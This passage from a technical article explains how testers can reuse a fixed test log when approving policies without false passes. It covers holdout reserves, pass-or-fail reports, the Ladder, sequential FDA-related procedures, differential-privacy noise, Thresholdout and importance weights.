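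The FDA also asks for separate results on the reused cases and on cases the developer has never used. A much better score on the reused cases suggests tuning. In the advertising example, the vote would score about 0.64 on the old log and 0.50 on new visitors. With only 250 new visitors, that gap would be close to three standard deviations, so the test would probably detect it. A sample that small would not detect a bias of 0.02, which could still be enough to cause a false pass.

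Some changes do not require new cases. The FDA says that new readers who do not know the earlier results may be enough if, for instance, the developer wants to study a new type of on-screen prompt and has not trained the algorithm between the two tests. This fits the reasoning above, since the algorithm does not depend on those results.

These controls are a fallback for developers who can't get enough new cases. The FDA doesn't state an error rate for them or say how small the limit on uses should be. The firewall blocks direct access to the data but lets summary results through, and the proposer in the advertising example needed only those results. The limit on uses, the growing database and the separate results for new cases therefore provide most of the protection against a proposer who learns from summaries.

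### Small test sets and the case for a reserve

Dividing a log protects against false passes, but it also makes good policies more likely to fail. Suppose a tester splits 10,000 trajectories into 100 parts of 100. Each score is 0 or 1, the baseline is 0.5, and a candidate has a true value of 0.6. With 600 trajectories, the candidate would pass more than 99% of the time. With 100, the required margin over the baseline grows from 0.05 to 0.12, and the candidate passes only about 30% of the time. If the 5% risk of a false pass has to cover all 100 tests, the margin is 0.195 and the candidate passes about 2.5% of the time.

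Splitting one log into k parts widens the margin by a factor of √k in every test, whereas the √(k/n) error of adaptive reuse is only a worst case. The wider margin applies even to the first candidate, which no earlier result could have influenced, and to every candidate from a proposer who ignores all results. With reuse, that first candidate could have been tested on all 10,000 trajectories.

Dividing the data does less harm when there is more of it. Dale and colleagues compare each of two effective treatments with a control group of 100 patients. When both comparisons use the whole control group, each has an 18% chance of missing the effect, and when they divide it, the chance rises to 30%. With groups ten times as large, the chance is negligible either way. Dale and colleagues consider the loss potentially intolerable in studies of rare subgroups, which are one of the main reasons for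 building large shared databases. They add that dividing a shared database may reward researchers who rush to claim their part first.

One reply is that not every test needs the full guarantee. The tester can hold back part of the log as a reserve and let the proposer use the rest with no limit on the number of tests or the detail of the results. The tester then uses the reserve only for candidates that somebody seriously intends to deploy. With 10,000 trajectories, the tester could reserve 4,610 for five such candidates. Each gets its own 922 trajectories, enough for a test at 1% risk with the usual margin of 0.05, so the risk of a false pass among the five is at most 5%. The candidate with a true value of 0.6 would again pass more than 99% of the time. The other 5,390 trajectories are available for all other tests.

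The exploratory results then carry no guarantee, but they do not need one, because a policy must pass a test on the reserve before it can be deployed. Machine learning competitions do something similar when they decide the final ranking on labels that the public leaderboard never used. The 8,000 held-back labels in Blum and Hardt's simulation could have served this purpose.

Dale and colleagues propose a related practice they call data temperance, in which researchers decide what size of effect matters and use only as much data as they need to detect it, because additional data bring diminishing returns. In the running example, if a candidate is expected to beat the baseline by 0.20, the test can use a margin of 0.10, and the candidate needs only 150 trajectories, instead of 600, for a 95% chance of passing. The same reserve can then support four times as many tests. Saving data also leaves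 some for questions nobody has thought of yet.

In their proposal, each study draws its own random sample from the whole database. Unlike in the reserve described here, these samples may overlap. With a million records and 10,000 per study, they calculate that over 2.8 million studies could be run with at most a 5% chance that any two share 500 records or more. This limits the dependence between any two studies but not what a proposer can learn from hundreds of them together, so it protects less well than unused data does.

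A reserve supports only a limited number of confirmed decisions, and the proposer can waste them. If the proposer overfits the exploratory data, it will send policies like the majority vote to the reserve, where they will almost certainly fail. Five such finalists use up the reserve, and the tester then has to collect more data or stop approving policies.

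## The case for reporting only pass or fail

A tester who cannot collect fresh data can still limit what each test reveals. If the proposer learns only whether a candidate passed, each report can lead to only two possible next candidates. The number of candidates the proposer could submit is then finite and easy to count, so the tester can correct for all of them, including those it never submits.

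### The tree of possible tests

If a proposer with a fixed strategy submits three candidates, the first, A, does not depend on any result. The second is B if A passes and C if A fails. B and C can each pass or fail, so there are four possible third candidates. The strategy therefore contains 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 candidates, although the tester will see only three. For k tests, the total is 2ᵏ − 1.

The log determines which path the proposer takes through this tree, but not which candidates are in it. Anyone who knew the strategy could list all seven before the tester opened the log. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to each candidate, and the union bound applies to the whole list. If the tester runs every test at a risk of δ/(2ᵏ − 1), the probability that at least one bad candidate in the tree would pass is at most δ. Every candidate the proposer submits is in the tree, so the whole-sequence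 risk is also at most δ.

The tester does not need to know the strategy, because the count is the same for every strategy. The proposer may also make random choices. For any given outcome of those choices, the strategy is again a fixed tree, and a bound that holds for every outcome also holds on average.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves a more general version. If the earlier reports, taken together, can have N different values, and for each fixed value the next test errs with probability at most p, then the next test errs with probability at most N × p, even though the reports depend on the data. This is called a description-length bound because the base-2 logarithm of N is the number of bits needed to write down the reports. It holds for any data distribution and any test that is a yes-or-no function of the logged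 data.

With Hoeffding's inequality, the tester needs ln((2ᵏ − 1)/δ)/(2τ²) trajectories, where δ is the whole-sequence risk. For 100 tests in the running example, this is 14,463 trajectories, which is 24 times as many as a single test needs but less than a tenth of the 152,000 needed to run 100 tests on separate data at the same whole-sequence risk. Each additional test adds about 139 trajectories, so the total still grows in proportion to k, as it does in the worst case for raw averages. Reporting only pass or fail gives the tester a guarantee with a known and fairly small constant.

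For 100 tests, the corrected risk per test is about 4 × 10⁻³². The t-test and the bootstrap rely on approximations that are worthless that far out in the tail, so a tester who wants to use them has to shrink the tree.

### What the tester has to enforce

The count of 2ᵏ − 1 is correct only if the proposer learns about the log solely from the reports. Even a hint from the tester that a candidate nearly passed adds branches that the correction does not cover. Sharing results between proposers also adds such branches. If two teams each submit 100 candidates and share their reports, they are in effect one proposer with 200 tests.

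The proposer may train on new data as long as these are independent of the log. An approved policy goes into use and generates new trajectories, so which data the proposer receives depends on earlier reports. The argument still holds, because we can imagine that a separate batch of new data was drawn in advance for every possible sequence of reports. All of these batches are independent of the log, and once they are drawn, the tree is as fixed as before. The argument fails if the new data overlap with the log, for instance because the same users appear in both.

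In *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter*, Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019) make the stricter assumption that the developer's decisions have no effect on the environment, which they call the most fundamental assumption in their model of developers. Deploying a policy would often violate this assumption, but the tree argument holds as long as the new data are independent of the log.

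A tester who does not know in advance how many tests there will be can use the same shrinking shares of the risk as with separate data, and split test j's share equally among its 2ʲ⁻¹ possible candidates. The hundredth test then needs 16,168 trajectories for the usual margin, about 12% more than if the tester had planned for exactly 100 tests.

### Stopping after a few passes

Most paths through the tree contain dozens of passes, and a search for one good policy never follows them. If the tester retires the log after the first pass, it tests a candidate only if all earlier ones failed. The tree then shrinks to a single path of 100 candidates, and 1,521 trajectories are enough, the same number as for a list of candidates fixed in advance. Daedalus relies on the same fact when it keeps its test set after failures and empties it after a success.

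Nakkiran and Błasiok build a general method on this in *The Generic Holdout*. A scientist explores one part of the data freely and tests hypotheses on the other part, learning only whether each one holds there. The scientist stops after r confirmed hypotheses, where r is small, or after k attempts. They show that at most about kʳ hypotheses could reach the test, so if a single test has risk p, the total risk is at most kʳ × p. The exact count of possible hypotheses is lower than kʳ. With 100 tests and a stop at the third pass, it is 166,750, while kʳ is one million.

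| Testing stops at | Possible candidates | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|
| First pass | 100 | 1,521 |
| Second pass | 5,050 | 2,305 |
| Third pass | 166,750 | 3,004 |
| Fifth pass | 79 million | 4,238 |
| Tenth pass | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 6,719 |
| No limit on passes | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 14,463 |

All rows are for up to 100 tests with a 5% risk across the whole sequence. For a fixed limit on passes, the requirement grows only with the logarithm of k, so allowing the proposer many more failed attempts raises it only slightly.

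If testing stops at the first pass, a scientist could in principle list every hypothesis in advance by pretending that each one had failed and thinking of the next. Nakkiran and Błasiok consider it more practical to get each real result before choosing the next hypothesis, because planning for 99 imaginary failures could take years of research or computing time.

The same count applies if the tester stops after a few failures instead of a few passes. This stopping rule suits a proposer whose candidates are nearly always good. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest it for journals that publish many studies of one public data set. The journal would keep part of the data in a vault, run a final check on each paper that has passed peer review, and replace the vault data only after the check has caught several false findings. *SparseValidate*, a method by Dwork and colleagues, similarly limits both the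 total number of checks and the number that find a problem.

### How little a demanding test reveals

The tester in the majority-vote example also gave one-bit reports, and the vote still reached an estimate of 0.64. Those reports showed whether each estimate was above 0.5. For a random policy, that is almost a fair coin toss, so each report carried close to a full bit of information about the log. A safety test with a baseline of 0.5 would have used a pass threshold of 0.577, which a random policy clears about 3 times in 10,000. With 97% probability, the proposer would have seen 101 failures. It would not have known which policies to reverse, so its vote would have been another random policy. Together, the 101 reports would have carried at most 0.4 bits of information about the log.

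This protection depends on what the proposer submits. A proposer with a policy that truly beats the baseline by a wide margin can mix it with the current policy until the mixture is right at the passing threshold. Small random changes to the mixture then determine whether it passes, and each report again carries nearly a full bit of information. The correction for the full tree has to cover this proposer too, so it is much larger than a typical search would require.

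### The Ladder

A tester can also prevent this kind of search by raising the passing threshold after every success. The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for competition leaderboards, does this. The organizer records the best score so far. If a new submission beats it by more than a step size η, the organizer publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise the organizer repeats the old best score, and the participant learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

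Scores lie between 0 and 1, and each improvement is at least η, so only about 1/η improvements are possible, however many submissions there are. A list of which submissions were improvements and what they scored is enough to reconstruct everything the participant has seen. Blum and Hardt show that this list takes at most (1/η + 2) × log₂(4k/η) bits for k submissions. The number of possible submissions is therefore at most 2 to that power, and a union bound over all of them completes the proof. A smaller η makes the scores more precise but allows more improvements. With the best choice of η, the error in the best score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whereas with ordinary leaderboard scores it can be on the order of √(k/n). Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than √(log k / n), even if all submissions are fixed in advance.

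In the running example, η = 0.05 gives 21 possible scores, and an exact count gives about 1.4 × 10²³ possible candidates for 100 tests. With the Ladder, the tester needs 11,259 trajectories for a 95% probability that no candidate's estimate is more than 0.05 too high. (Rounding can add up to 0.025 to a published score.) Unlimited pass-or-fail reports against a fixed bar need more, 14,463, even though the Ladder also shows the proposer scores. For 1,000 tests, the Ladder needs about 20,600 trajectories and a fixed bar needs about 139,000.

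However, the proposer learns nothing about a candidate that beats the baseline but not the best policy so far. That is acceptable if the goal is to find one good policy to deploy, but less suitable if an organization needs several approved policies, say for different groups of patients.

A good step size is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets it automatically. The step is the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the best one so far, which corresponds to a significance test at roughly the 15% level. They describe this test as mainly heuristic because it ignores adaptive choice and the number of tests, so the proof does not cover it. It still did well against the majority-vote attack on 4,000 random labels. The attacker combined only the submissions that had improved the best score, since the others gave no information, and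 the resulting bias was no larger than expected by chance from the best of k random submissions. After each improvement, the chance that another random submission improves the best score drops by a constant factor, so the number of improvements grows only with log k.

Blum and Hardt then used the Ladder to recompute the leaderboard of a real Kaggle competition on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions and 200 teams. The ranking barely changed. A few entries in the top ten moved by one or two places, and the differences were not statistically significant. The competition had shown little overfitting, so this result mainly indicates that the Ladder does not distort the ranking when overfitting is low.

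The Ladder loses much of its advantage if a participant can open several accounts, each with its own best score. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A tester would therefore have to keep a single combined record for all the people who might share results.

### Pass or fail as a routine step in software development

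Software developers already work with pass-or-fail reports. In continuous integration, every change to a program triggers automatic tests, and the developer learns whether the change passed. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) extends this practice to machine learning. An integration team supplies labeled test data and writes a condition, such as that a new model must be at least two percentage points more accurate than the old one. The ease.ml/ci system computes how many test examples the condition requires, checks each new model, and alerts the team when it has to supply a new test set. The team can then give the old set to the developers for training and error analysis.

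The integration team chooses among three kinds of feedback:

- With *full* feedback, the developer sees every result immediately, and the program corrects for 2ᵏ possible candidates.
- With *none*, the program accepts every change and emails the real result to someone outside the development team. The developers cannot adapt to it, so the correction is the same as for a fixed list.
- With *firstChange*, the developer sees each result until the first pass (or, in the opposite version, the first failure), and then the team has to replace the test set.

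If testing stops at the first pass, *firstChange* needs no more data than *none*, and it gives the developer an immediate answer after each test.

Renggli and colleagues consider 32 tests with a total risk of 0.01%. With full feedback, checking whether accuracy exceeds 80% requires 6,279 labels at a margin of 5 percentage points and 156,955 at a margin of 1 point. At the 1-point margin, a single test would need about 46,000 labels and a fixed list of 32 about 63,000, so full feedback requires roughly two and a half times as many labels as a fixed list. The margin matters far more than the number of tests, since narrowing it from 5 points to 1 multiplies the requirement by 25.

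They consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels per month practical for many of their users, because two to four engineers can produce that many in a day at two seconds per label. For some common conditions, they reduce the requirement by up to a factor of 100, partly because a new model usually changes few of the old model's predictions, so the difference between the two varies little from one example to the next. A policy test could also need less data if the candidate differs from the current policy in only a few decisions. But a trajectory that covers a day in a patient's life takes much more time to collect than a two-second label, and importance weights increase the number of trajectories needed.

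### Reassigning the error budget after a pass

Dividing the risk equally over the whole tree assigns nearly all of it to candidates that will never be tested, so many good candidates fail. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) try to reduce these failures among updates to medical prediction models. Four of the six authors worked at the FDA, whose interest in letting manufacturers update such software motivated the paper.

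Their main tool is to reuse the risk assigned to a candidate that has passed. An extreme case shows why this is valid. Suppose the tester assigns the whole 5% to the first test, reuses it after each pass, and stops testing at the first failure. The candidates that the proposer would submit if every test passed form a single fixed list. A false pass can occur only if the first bad candidate on this list passes, because a failure would end the testing, and the probability of that pass is at most 5%. In the running example, 600 trajectories are therefore enough for any number of tests, as long as no candidate fails.

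In the general version, the tester divides the risk over the tree in advance. When a candidate passes, its share moves to the tests that would follow on that branch. If the candidate was bad, an error has already happened, and further errors do not change the probability of at least one error. If it was good, its test could not have produced a false pass, so its share was still available. When a candidate fails, its share is lost. Feng and colleagues prove that the risk over the whole sequence stays within its limit whatever strategy the proposer uses.

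They add two methods that account for the similarity between models. Successive versions of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so their test results are strongly correlated and the union bound overstates the total risk. If the developer resubmitted a failed model unchanged, for example, the second test would add no risk. For each run of failures after a pass, one method computes how much new risk each test adds and sets that test's threshold accordingly. It needs only the models that the developer has actually submitted.

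The other method asks the developer to specify in advance exactly how to produce hypothetical updates, such as by retraining on all data received so far. The tester computes these models but never approves them or reveals their results. If the real candidates stay close to the hypothetical ones, the required correction is closer to that for k fixed candidates than to that for 2ᵏ − 1. A developer who departs from the plan loses some of this benefit, but the guarantee still holds.

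#### A developer who overfits

In the first of two simulations, Feng and colleagues tested whether the procedures avoid approving bad models. The test set had 100 observations, the developer could submit 50 modifications, and the permitted chance of at least one bad approval was 10%. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random positive case than to a random negative one. The initial model was the best possible, so every modification made it worse. The developer changed the weight of one irrelevant variable at a time, up or down, and continued in the same direction whenever the tester approved.

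When the tester ran every test at the 10% level without a correction, it approved at least one worse model in 75% of the 400 repetitions. The AUC appeared from the tests to have risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average. The developer in these runs also saw only approvals and rejections, so reporting only pass or fail is not enough without the correction. All the corrected procedures, including the simple equal division, kept the error rate to the 10% target.

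#### A developer with good updates

The second simulation measured how many good models were approved. The developer received a steady stream of new data, retrained the model on it, and submitted an update only when its estimated chance of approval was at least 50%. The test set had 800 observations and the limit was 15 tests. Dividing the risk equally among the 32,767 possible candidates leaves about 0.0003% for each.

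| Procedure | Average number of approvals |
|---|---|
| Equal division over the tree | 2 |
| Reassigning the risk after approvals | 4.5 |
| Also using correlation between submitted models | 5 |
| Also using correlation with a prespecified plan | 5.5 |

The last approved model had an average AUC of 0.80 under the best procedure and 0.75 under equal division. Most of the gain in approvals comes from reassigning the risk, which requires no knowledge of how the models are related. The simulation favors reassignment because most of the updates were real improvements. A proposer whose candidates nearly always fail would have little risk to reassign.

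Feng and colleagues also applied the procedures to intensive-care data, using a model that predicts 30 minutes ahead whether a patient's mean arterial pressure will fall to a dangerous level, below 65 mmHg over five minutes. They trained the first version on 40 admissions, retrained it as more admissions arrived, and tested up to 15 updates on the same 500 admissions. To pass, an update had to increase the AUC and keep the average predicted risk within 5 percentage points of the actual rate. The procedures ranked in the same order as in the simulation but differed less, because the model improved quickly at first and then more slowly. These results come from only 40 repetitions.

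The tests in these experiments assume that the estimated AUC is approximately normal. The proofs extend the individual test's error rate to the whole sequence, so if that rate is approximate, the guarantee for the sequence is too. The simulation with 100 observations is encouraging, but it covers one kind of model and one way of overfitting.

### When developers want more than one bit

A developer whose candidate fails would like to know by how much it failed and on which cases. *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects* (2025) advises teams to record a model's performance metrics at every change, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that developers often want p-values and confidence intervals. A developer who sees only "fail" might also abandon a good policy that narrowly missed the threshold.

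Most of this detail can come from the search data, which the proposer may examine without limit. In ease.ml/meter, a program built by Hubis and colleagues, developers have full access to a validation set and study the model's errors there, while the program keeps the test set encrypted. After many rounds, the developers may overfit the validation set, which makes its scores too optimistic. For each new model, the program shows one of five signals to indicate how far the validation score has drifted from the test score. It also limits how far the test score can be from the model's true performance, and alerts developers that they need new test data when it can no longer guarantee that limit. Hubis and colleagues report that this can require a tenth as much test data as using a new set for every model.

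The tester can also give more detailed reports, but these require more data. If each report can take L values instead of two, there are (Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1) possible candidates, and the required number of trajectories grows roughly with the logarithm of L. For 100 tests in the running example, five-level reports need about 32,500 trajectories and ten-level reports about 46,200. Reporting every estimate to two decimal places needs about 92,000, which is more than six times the number for pass or fail but less than the 152,000 needed with separate data.

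Reporting estimates requires much less data if only passing candidates receive them. Suppose testing stops at the third pass and the tester reveals each passing candidate's estimate, rounded to a multiple of 0.05. Dwork and colleagues point out that the count then increases only by a factor of L for each pass. In the running example, the requirement rises from 3,004 trajectories to 4,197. They think a separate data set for the estimates is more efficient in many cases, and Nakkiran and Błasiok recommend one for p-values. Three approved policies can share such a set if the tester opens it only after all testing has ended. Another 958 trajectories are then enough to estimate all three values to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, and the proposer can see these estimates in full.

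## The case for adding noise to test results

A tester who adds random noise to the estimates can report a number for every candidate and still hide most of the chance patterns in the log. The noise only needs to be a few times larger than the random error already in the estimates. The amount of data needed then grows with the square root of the number of tests, while it grows at least in proportion to the number of tests with separate data, raw averages or unlimited pass-or-fail reports.

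The majority vote shows the effect of noise on a small scale. In the log of 1,000 visitors, the estimates for random policies vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.022. Suppose the tester adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each estimate before reporting whether it is above 0.5. The proposer still reverses the policies that seem to score below 0.5, but the reports are now close to coin tosses. On each click, an adjusted policy matches the coin's pick only 0.4 percentage points more often than chance, down from 1.8. The vote among 101 policies then matches about 53% of the clicks instead of 64%, and the vote's lower bound is 0.45, below the true value of 0.5. But an honest proposer also gets estimates that are typically off by 0.1. A larger log allows much smaller noise.

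### Limiting the influence of one trajectory

The method comes from research on privacy, where the aim is to publish statistics about a group while revealing very little about any one member. A tester is (ε, β)-differentially private if, for any two logs that differ in one trajectory and any set E of possible reports,

P(reports in E | first log) ≤ e^ε × P(reports in E | second log) + β.

The logs are fixed, so the probabilities come from the tester's noise. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0, replacing one trajectory can make an outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. The term β is a small allowance for rare outcomes that exceed this limit. Bassily and colleagues stress that the property is useful for testing even when the data are not about people.

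Suppose the tester averages n scores between 0 and 1, one per trajectory. Replacing one trajectory changes this average by at most 1/n. The tester adds noise from the Laplace distribution, whose density at x is proportional to exp(−nε|x|). Shifting the center of this distribution by at most 1/n changes the density at any point by a factor of at most exp(nε × 1/n) = e^ε, which is the limit set by the definition.

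With 10,000 trajectories and ε = 0.1, the average size of the noise is 0.001, while the standard deviation of the estimate can be as high as 0.005. As the number of trajectories, n, grows, the noise for one report shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the sampling error only in proportion to 1/√n, so with a large log, adding noise to a single report barely reduces its accuracy.

Changing one trajectory in the log hardly changes the plain average, but a proposer can turn a tiny numerical difference into a completely different next candidate. For instance, it could submit one policy if the fourth decimal is even and another if it is odd. Smith therefore requires the distribution of the reports to be stable, rather than their numerical values. This kind of stability survives any further processing. If the proposer sees the log only through differentially private reports, then anything it computes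 from them, including its next candidate, is differentially private with the same ε and β, so the tester does not have to know how the proposer works. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* notes that older notions of stability in machine learning lack this property, so they give no guarantee about the candidates an arbitrary proposer would produce.

### Why the next candidate cannot overfit

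A short proof shows that such a candidate has little bias. Bassily and colleagues trace the idea to the computer scientist Frank McSherry. Suppose the reports are differentially private with β = 0 and the proposer uses them to choose a new candidate. The proof compares the original log with a copy in which one trajectory was replaced by a fresh one before testing began. By the definition of differential privacy, each possible candidate is at most e^ε times as likely to be chosen with the original log as with the altered copy. With the altered copy, the replaced trajectory has no influence on the choice, so the chosen candidate's expected score on that trajectory equals the candidate's true value. With the original log, the expected score on that trajectory is therefore at most e^ε times the expected true value. The same bound holds for every trajectory in the log, and so for the average score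 across them.

For scores between 0 and 1, the expected bias is at most e^ε − 1 + β, or about ε when ε is small. In the advertising log, suppose the 101 reports together are differentially private with ε = 0.05 and β = 0. Every policy there has a true value of 0.5, so any candidate built from the reports has an expected estimate of at most 0.5 × e^0.05 ≈ 0.526, however the proposer combines them.

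A candidate could have almost no bias in most logs and a very large bias in a few, so a small average bias does not establish a confidence level. To rule this out, Bassily and colleagues use a hypothetical monitor that has the true distribution and is applied to many copies of the exchange, each on its own log. The monitor selects the worst error in any copy. If a single exchange had a 1% chance of a large error, a monitor applied to 100 copies would find one more often than not. But the monitor only processes differentially private reports, so its choice is also differentially private, and an extension of the replacement argument shows that it cannot find large errors that often.

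*A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) replaces the monitor with a simpler thought experiment. After the last report, someone replaces the log with a new one, drawing each possible log with its probability given the reports. Every combination of log and reports is as likely as before, so the reports must be as accurate for the new log as they were for the original. But the tester fixed the reports before the redraw, so they can be accurate for most redrawn logs only if they are close to the average result over all of those logs.

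Differential privacy ensures that a trajectory's presence in the log changes the probability of the reports by at most a factor of e^ε. By Bayes' rule, the reports change the probability that the trajectory is in the log by at most the same factor. The average over the redrawn logs is therefore within about ε of the true value.

Adding the two parts gives the transfer theorem, so called because it transfers accuracy from the log to the distribution behind it. Suppose all reports are within α of the log's raw averages, except with probability γ. Then for any positive numbers c and d, all reports are within

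α + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d

of the true values, except with probability γ/c + β/d. Here α is the error from the noise, e^ε − 1 is the bias that the noise fails to prevent, and c and d are small extra margins. The tester can make γ and β tiny at little cost, because the required noise grows only with the square root of the logarithms of 1/γ and 1/β.

### How the privacy loss adds up

Each new report reveals a little more about the log. If k reports each satisfy the definition with their own ε, then together they satisfy it with the sum, kε. This holds even if each candidate depends on all earlier reports. It is also too pessimistic. A report is slight evidence for or against the presence of a given trajectory, and the evidence from many reports largely cancels out, like the steps of a random walk. Dwork and colleagues, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, use the sharper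 rule

total ε = √(2k ln(1/β′)) × ε + kε(e^ε − 1),

where β′ is an extra allowance that the tester adds to β. For 100 reports with ε = 0.01 each, simple addition gives 1, and the sharper rule gives 0.54 with β′ set to one in a million. For 10,000 reports with ε = 0.001 each, addition gives 10 and the sharper rule still gives 0.54.

This is the source of the square root. If the noise in each report has standard deviation σ, the total ε after k reports is roughly √k/(nσ), leaving out logarithms. The total error is then about

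σ + √k/(nσ).

More noise increases the first term and reduces the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at σ = k^(1/4)/√n. With 100 tests, this is about three times 1/√n, the scale of the sampling error. The total error is then proportional to k^(1/4)/√n, while the error of raw averages can be as large as √(k/n). To keep the error below τ, the tester needs on the order of √k/τ² trajectories, instead of k/τ². Dwork and colleagues first proved that √k/τ^2.5 trajectories are enough, and Bassily and colleagues removed the extra factor of 1/√τ, which is about 4.5 at τ = 0.05.

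The constants are large, however. Jung and colleagues give an explicit error bound for Gaussian noise. In the running example, with 100 tests, a margin of 0.05 and a 5% risk across the whole sequence, the bound requires about 320,000 trajectories and noise with a standard deviation of 0.0046. That many trajectories is about twice the 152,000 needed with separate data and 22 times the 14,463 needed for unlimited pass-or-fail reports. Adding noise starts to require fewer trajectories than separate data at between 300 and 400 tests, than reporting estimates to two decimals at about 1,500, and than pass-or-fail reports at about 80,000. Going from 100 to 10,000 tests raises the requirement less than 12-fold, to about 3.7 million trajectories.

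Jung and colleagues improved on the constants of earlier proofs, and they think one more improvement is possible because the terms γ/c and β/d come from a crude step in the proof. On this evidence, a tester with a few dozen candidates and one log has little reason to add noise to every estimate. The case for noise is much stronger when an automated proposer submits thousands of candidates and needs a score for each.

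### Thresholdout

Most of those scores do not need to come from the test data. If a candidate's score on the search data is about right, the tester only has to confirm it. *Thresholdout*, a reusable holdout by Dwork and colleagues, uses the test data for a correction only when the two scores disagree. The tester chooses a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B, and then proceeds as follows:

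1. The tester adds Laplace noise to T to get a hidden threshold.
2. For each candidate, it computes the average score on the search data and on the test data.
3. It adds fresh noise to the hidden threshold and checks whether the difference between the two averages exceeds the result.
4. If it does not, the tester returns the search-data score. The proposer could have computed this score itself, so it learns only that the two roughly agree.
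5. If it does, the tester returns the test-data score with added noise, reduces the budget by one and draws a new hidden threshold.
6. When the budget reaches zero, the tester stops answering.

The comparison needs noise because a fixed threshold would reveal exactly which candidates fall just above or below it. With noise, one trajectory has little effect on the outcome of any comparison. A known result on such comparisons shows that the total privacy loss comes only from the answers that reduce the budget, so confirmations add nothing to it.

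Dwork and colleagues prove that, with enough test data, all answers are within τ of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee lasts until the proposer has submitted B candidates whose search-data scores are wrong by more than τ/2. The required amount of test data, n, grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates and, when B is large, roughly with √B. The number of candidates can therefore be exponential in n, as long as B grows more slowly than n². A proposer who rarely overfits the search data can keep testing candidates almost indefinitely.

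A safety test can use a one-sided version that makes fewer corrections. Because a false pass requires an estimate that is too high, the tester can correct only those search-data scores that exceed the test-data score by more than the threshold. The initial estimate can also come from a simulator or the proposer's own guess instead of search data. If the proposer of random policies guessed 0.5 for each of them, a tester with a large enough log would confirm nearly every guess, and the reports would contain almost no information to combine into a vote.

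An earlier algorithm in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* has a similar advantage when candidates come in rounds. It needs on the order of r × log(k)/τ² trajectories for r rounds. The tester doesn't need to know where one round ends and the next begins, and a round uses up data only if it causes overfitting.

### An experiment with 10,000 useless variables

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on artificial data for a classification task. They drew 10,000 variables for each data point from a normal distribution and assigned each point one of two labels at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They used 10,000 points for training and another 10,000 for the holdout set.

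The simulated analyst computed each variable's correlation with the label in the training and holdout sets. It kept the variables whose correlations had the same sign in both sets and were at least 1/√n = 0.01 in size. It then built a classifier from the k remaining variables with the strongest training correlations, each voting on the label in the direction of its correlation, and measured the classifier's accuracy on the same holdout set.

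With 500 variables and an ordinary holdout set, accuracy averaged more than 63% over 100 runs, both in training and on the holdout. On fresh data it was 50%. The holdout set did not reveal the overfitting because the analyst had already used it to choose the variables. According to Dwork and colleagues, cross-validation and the bootstrap would not have solved the problem either, since both would use the same data to choose the variables and to test the result.

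When the analyst could consult the holdout set only through Thresholdout, the resulting classifier did essentially no better on the holdout set than on fresh data. Thresholdout returned the training value whenever the training and holdout values were within about 0.04 of each other. Two independent averages over 10,000 points of noise typically differ by only 0.014, so the analyst learned nothing new about nearly all variables. When the training and holdout scores were within 0.04 of each other, the reported accuracy could still be wrong by up to that amount.

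In a second experiment, 20 of the variables had a weak real relationship with the label, which shifted their averages by 0.06 up or down. The analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout, so it did not hide real effects.

Both experiments used less cautious settings than the proof requires, and Gaussian noise instead of Laplace. With the proof's constants, the running example would need about 5.5 million test trajectories for 100 candidates, even if the budget allowed only one correction. Dwork and colleagues say these constants are not meant for direct use. The experiments show that much less data can be enough against one fixed way of overfitting, but a tester who relies on such settings gives up the guarantee for other proposers.

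### Large importance weights

In policy tests, the largest possible score determines how much noise the tester needs. If importance-weighted returns range from 0 to b, replacing one trajectory can change the average by b/n, compared with 1/n for scores between 0 and 1. The Laplace noise must therefore be b times larger to keep the same ε. For example, in a log of 1,000 trajectories, one trajectory with a weight of 500 and a return of 1 adds 0.5 to the estimate, so small noise would not hide whether it is in the log.

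The noise has to scale with the largest possible score, not the largest score in the log, because the definition covers every log that differs in one trajectory, including one in which an extreme weight replaces an ordinary one. Noise based on the largest recorded weight would also reveal something about that weight.

Jung and colleagues extend the transfer theorem to averages that one trajectory can change by any fixed amount. For importance-weighted returns, the noise and the bias term both grow by a factor of b, the largest weight, which brings the bias to about b(e^ε − 1). To keep the same margin, the tester must shrink both by a factor of b, which takes b² times as much data, as it does with Hoeffding's inequality. In the advertising example with b = 4, 100 noisy reports would need about 5 million trajectories instead of 320,000. With ten such decisions in a row, the largest weight is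 4¹⁰. For a log of 10,000 trajectories and a single report with ε = 0.1, the noise would then average more than 1,000 in size, while the value being estimated is between 0 and 1.

Capping each score at a threshold c replaces b with c. Thomas and colleagues did this to tighten their lower bounds. Capping also lowers the expected score, so a good policy may fail. The reduction depends on how far the candidate departs from the behavior policy. The table compares two candidates that each make ten advertising decisions in a row. The behavior policy shows B with probability 0.2 each time, and every return is 1, so the true value of both candidates is 1.

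| Probability of showing B | Largest weight | Expected score with a cap of 5 | Reduction in data needed for a given margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 58 | 0.984 | 133 times |
| 0.8 | 1,048,576 | 0.065 | 44 billion times |

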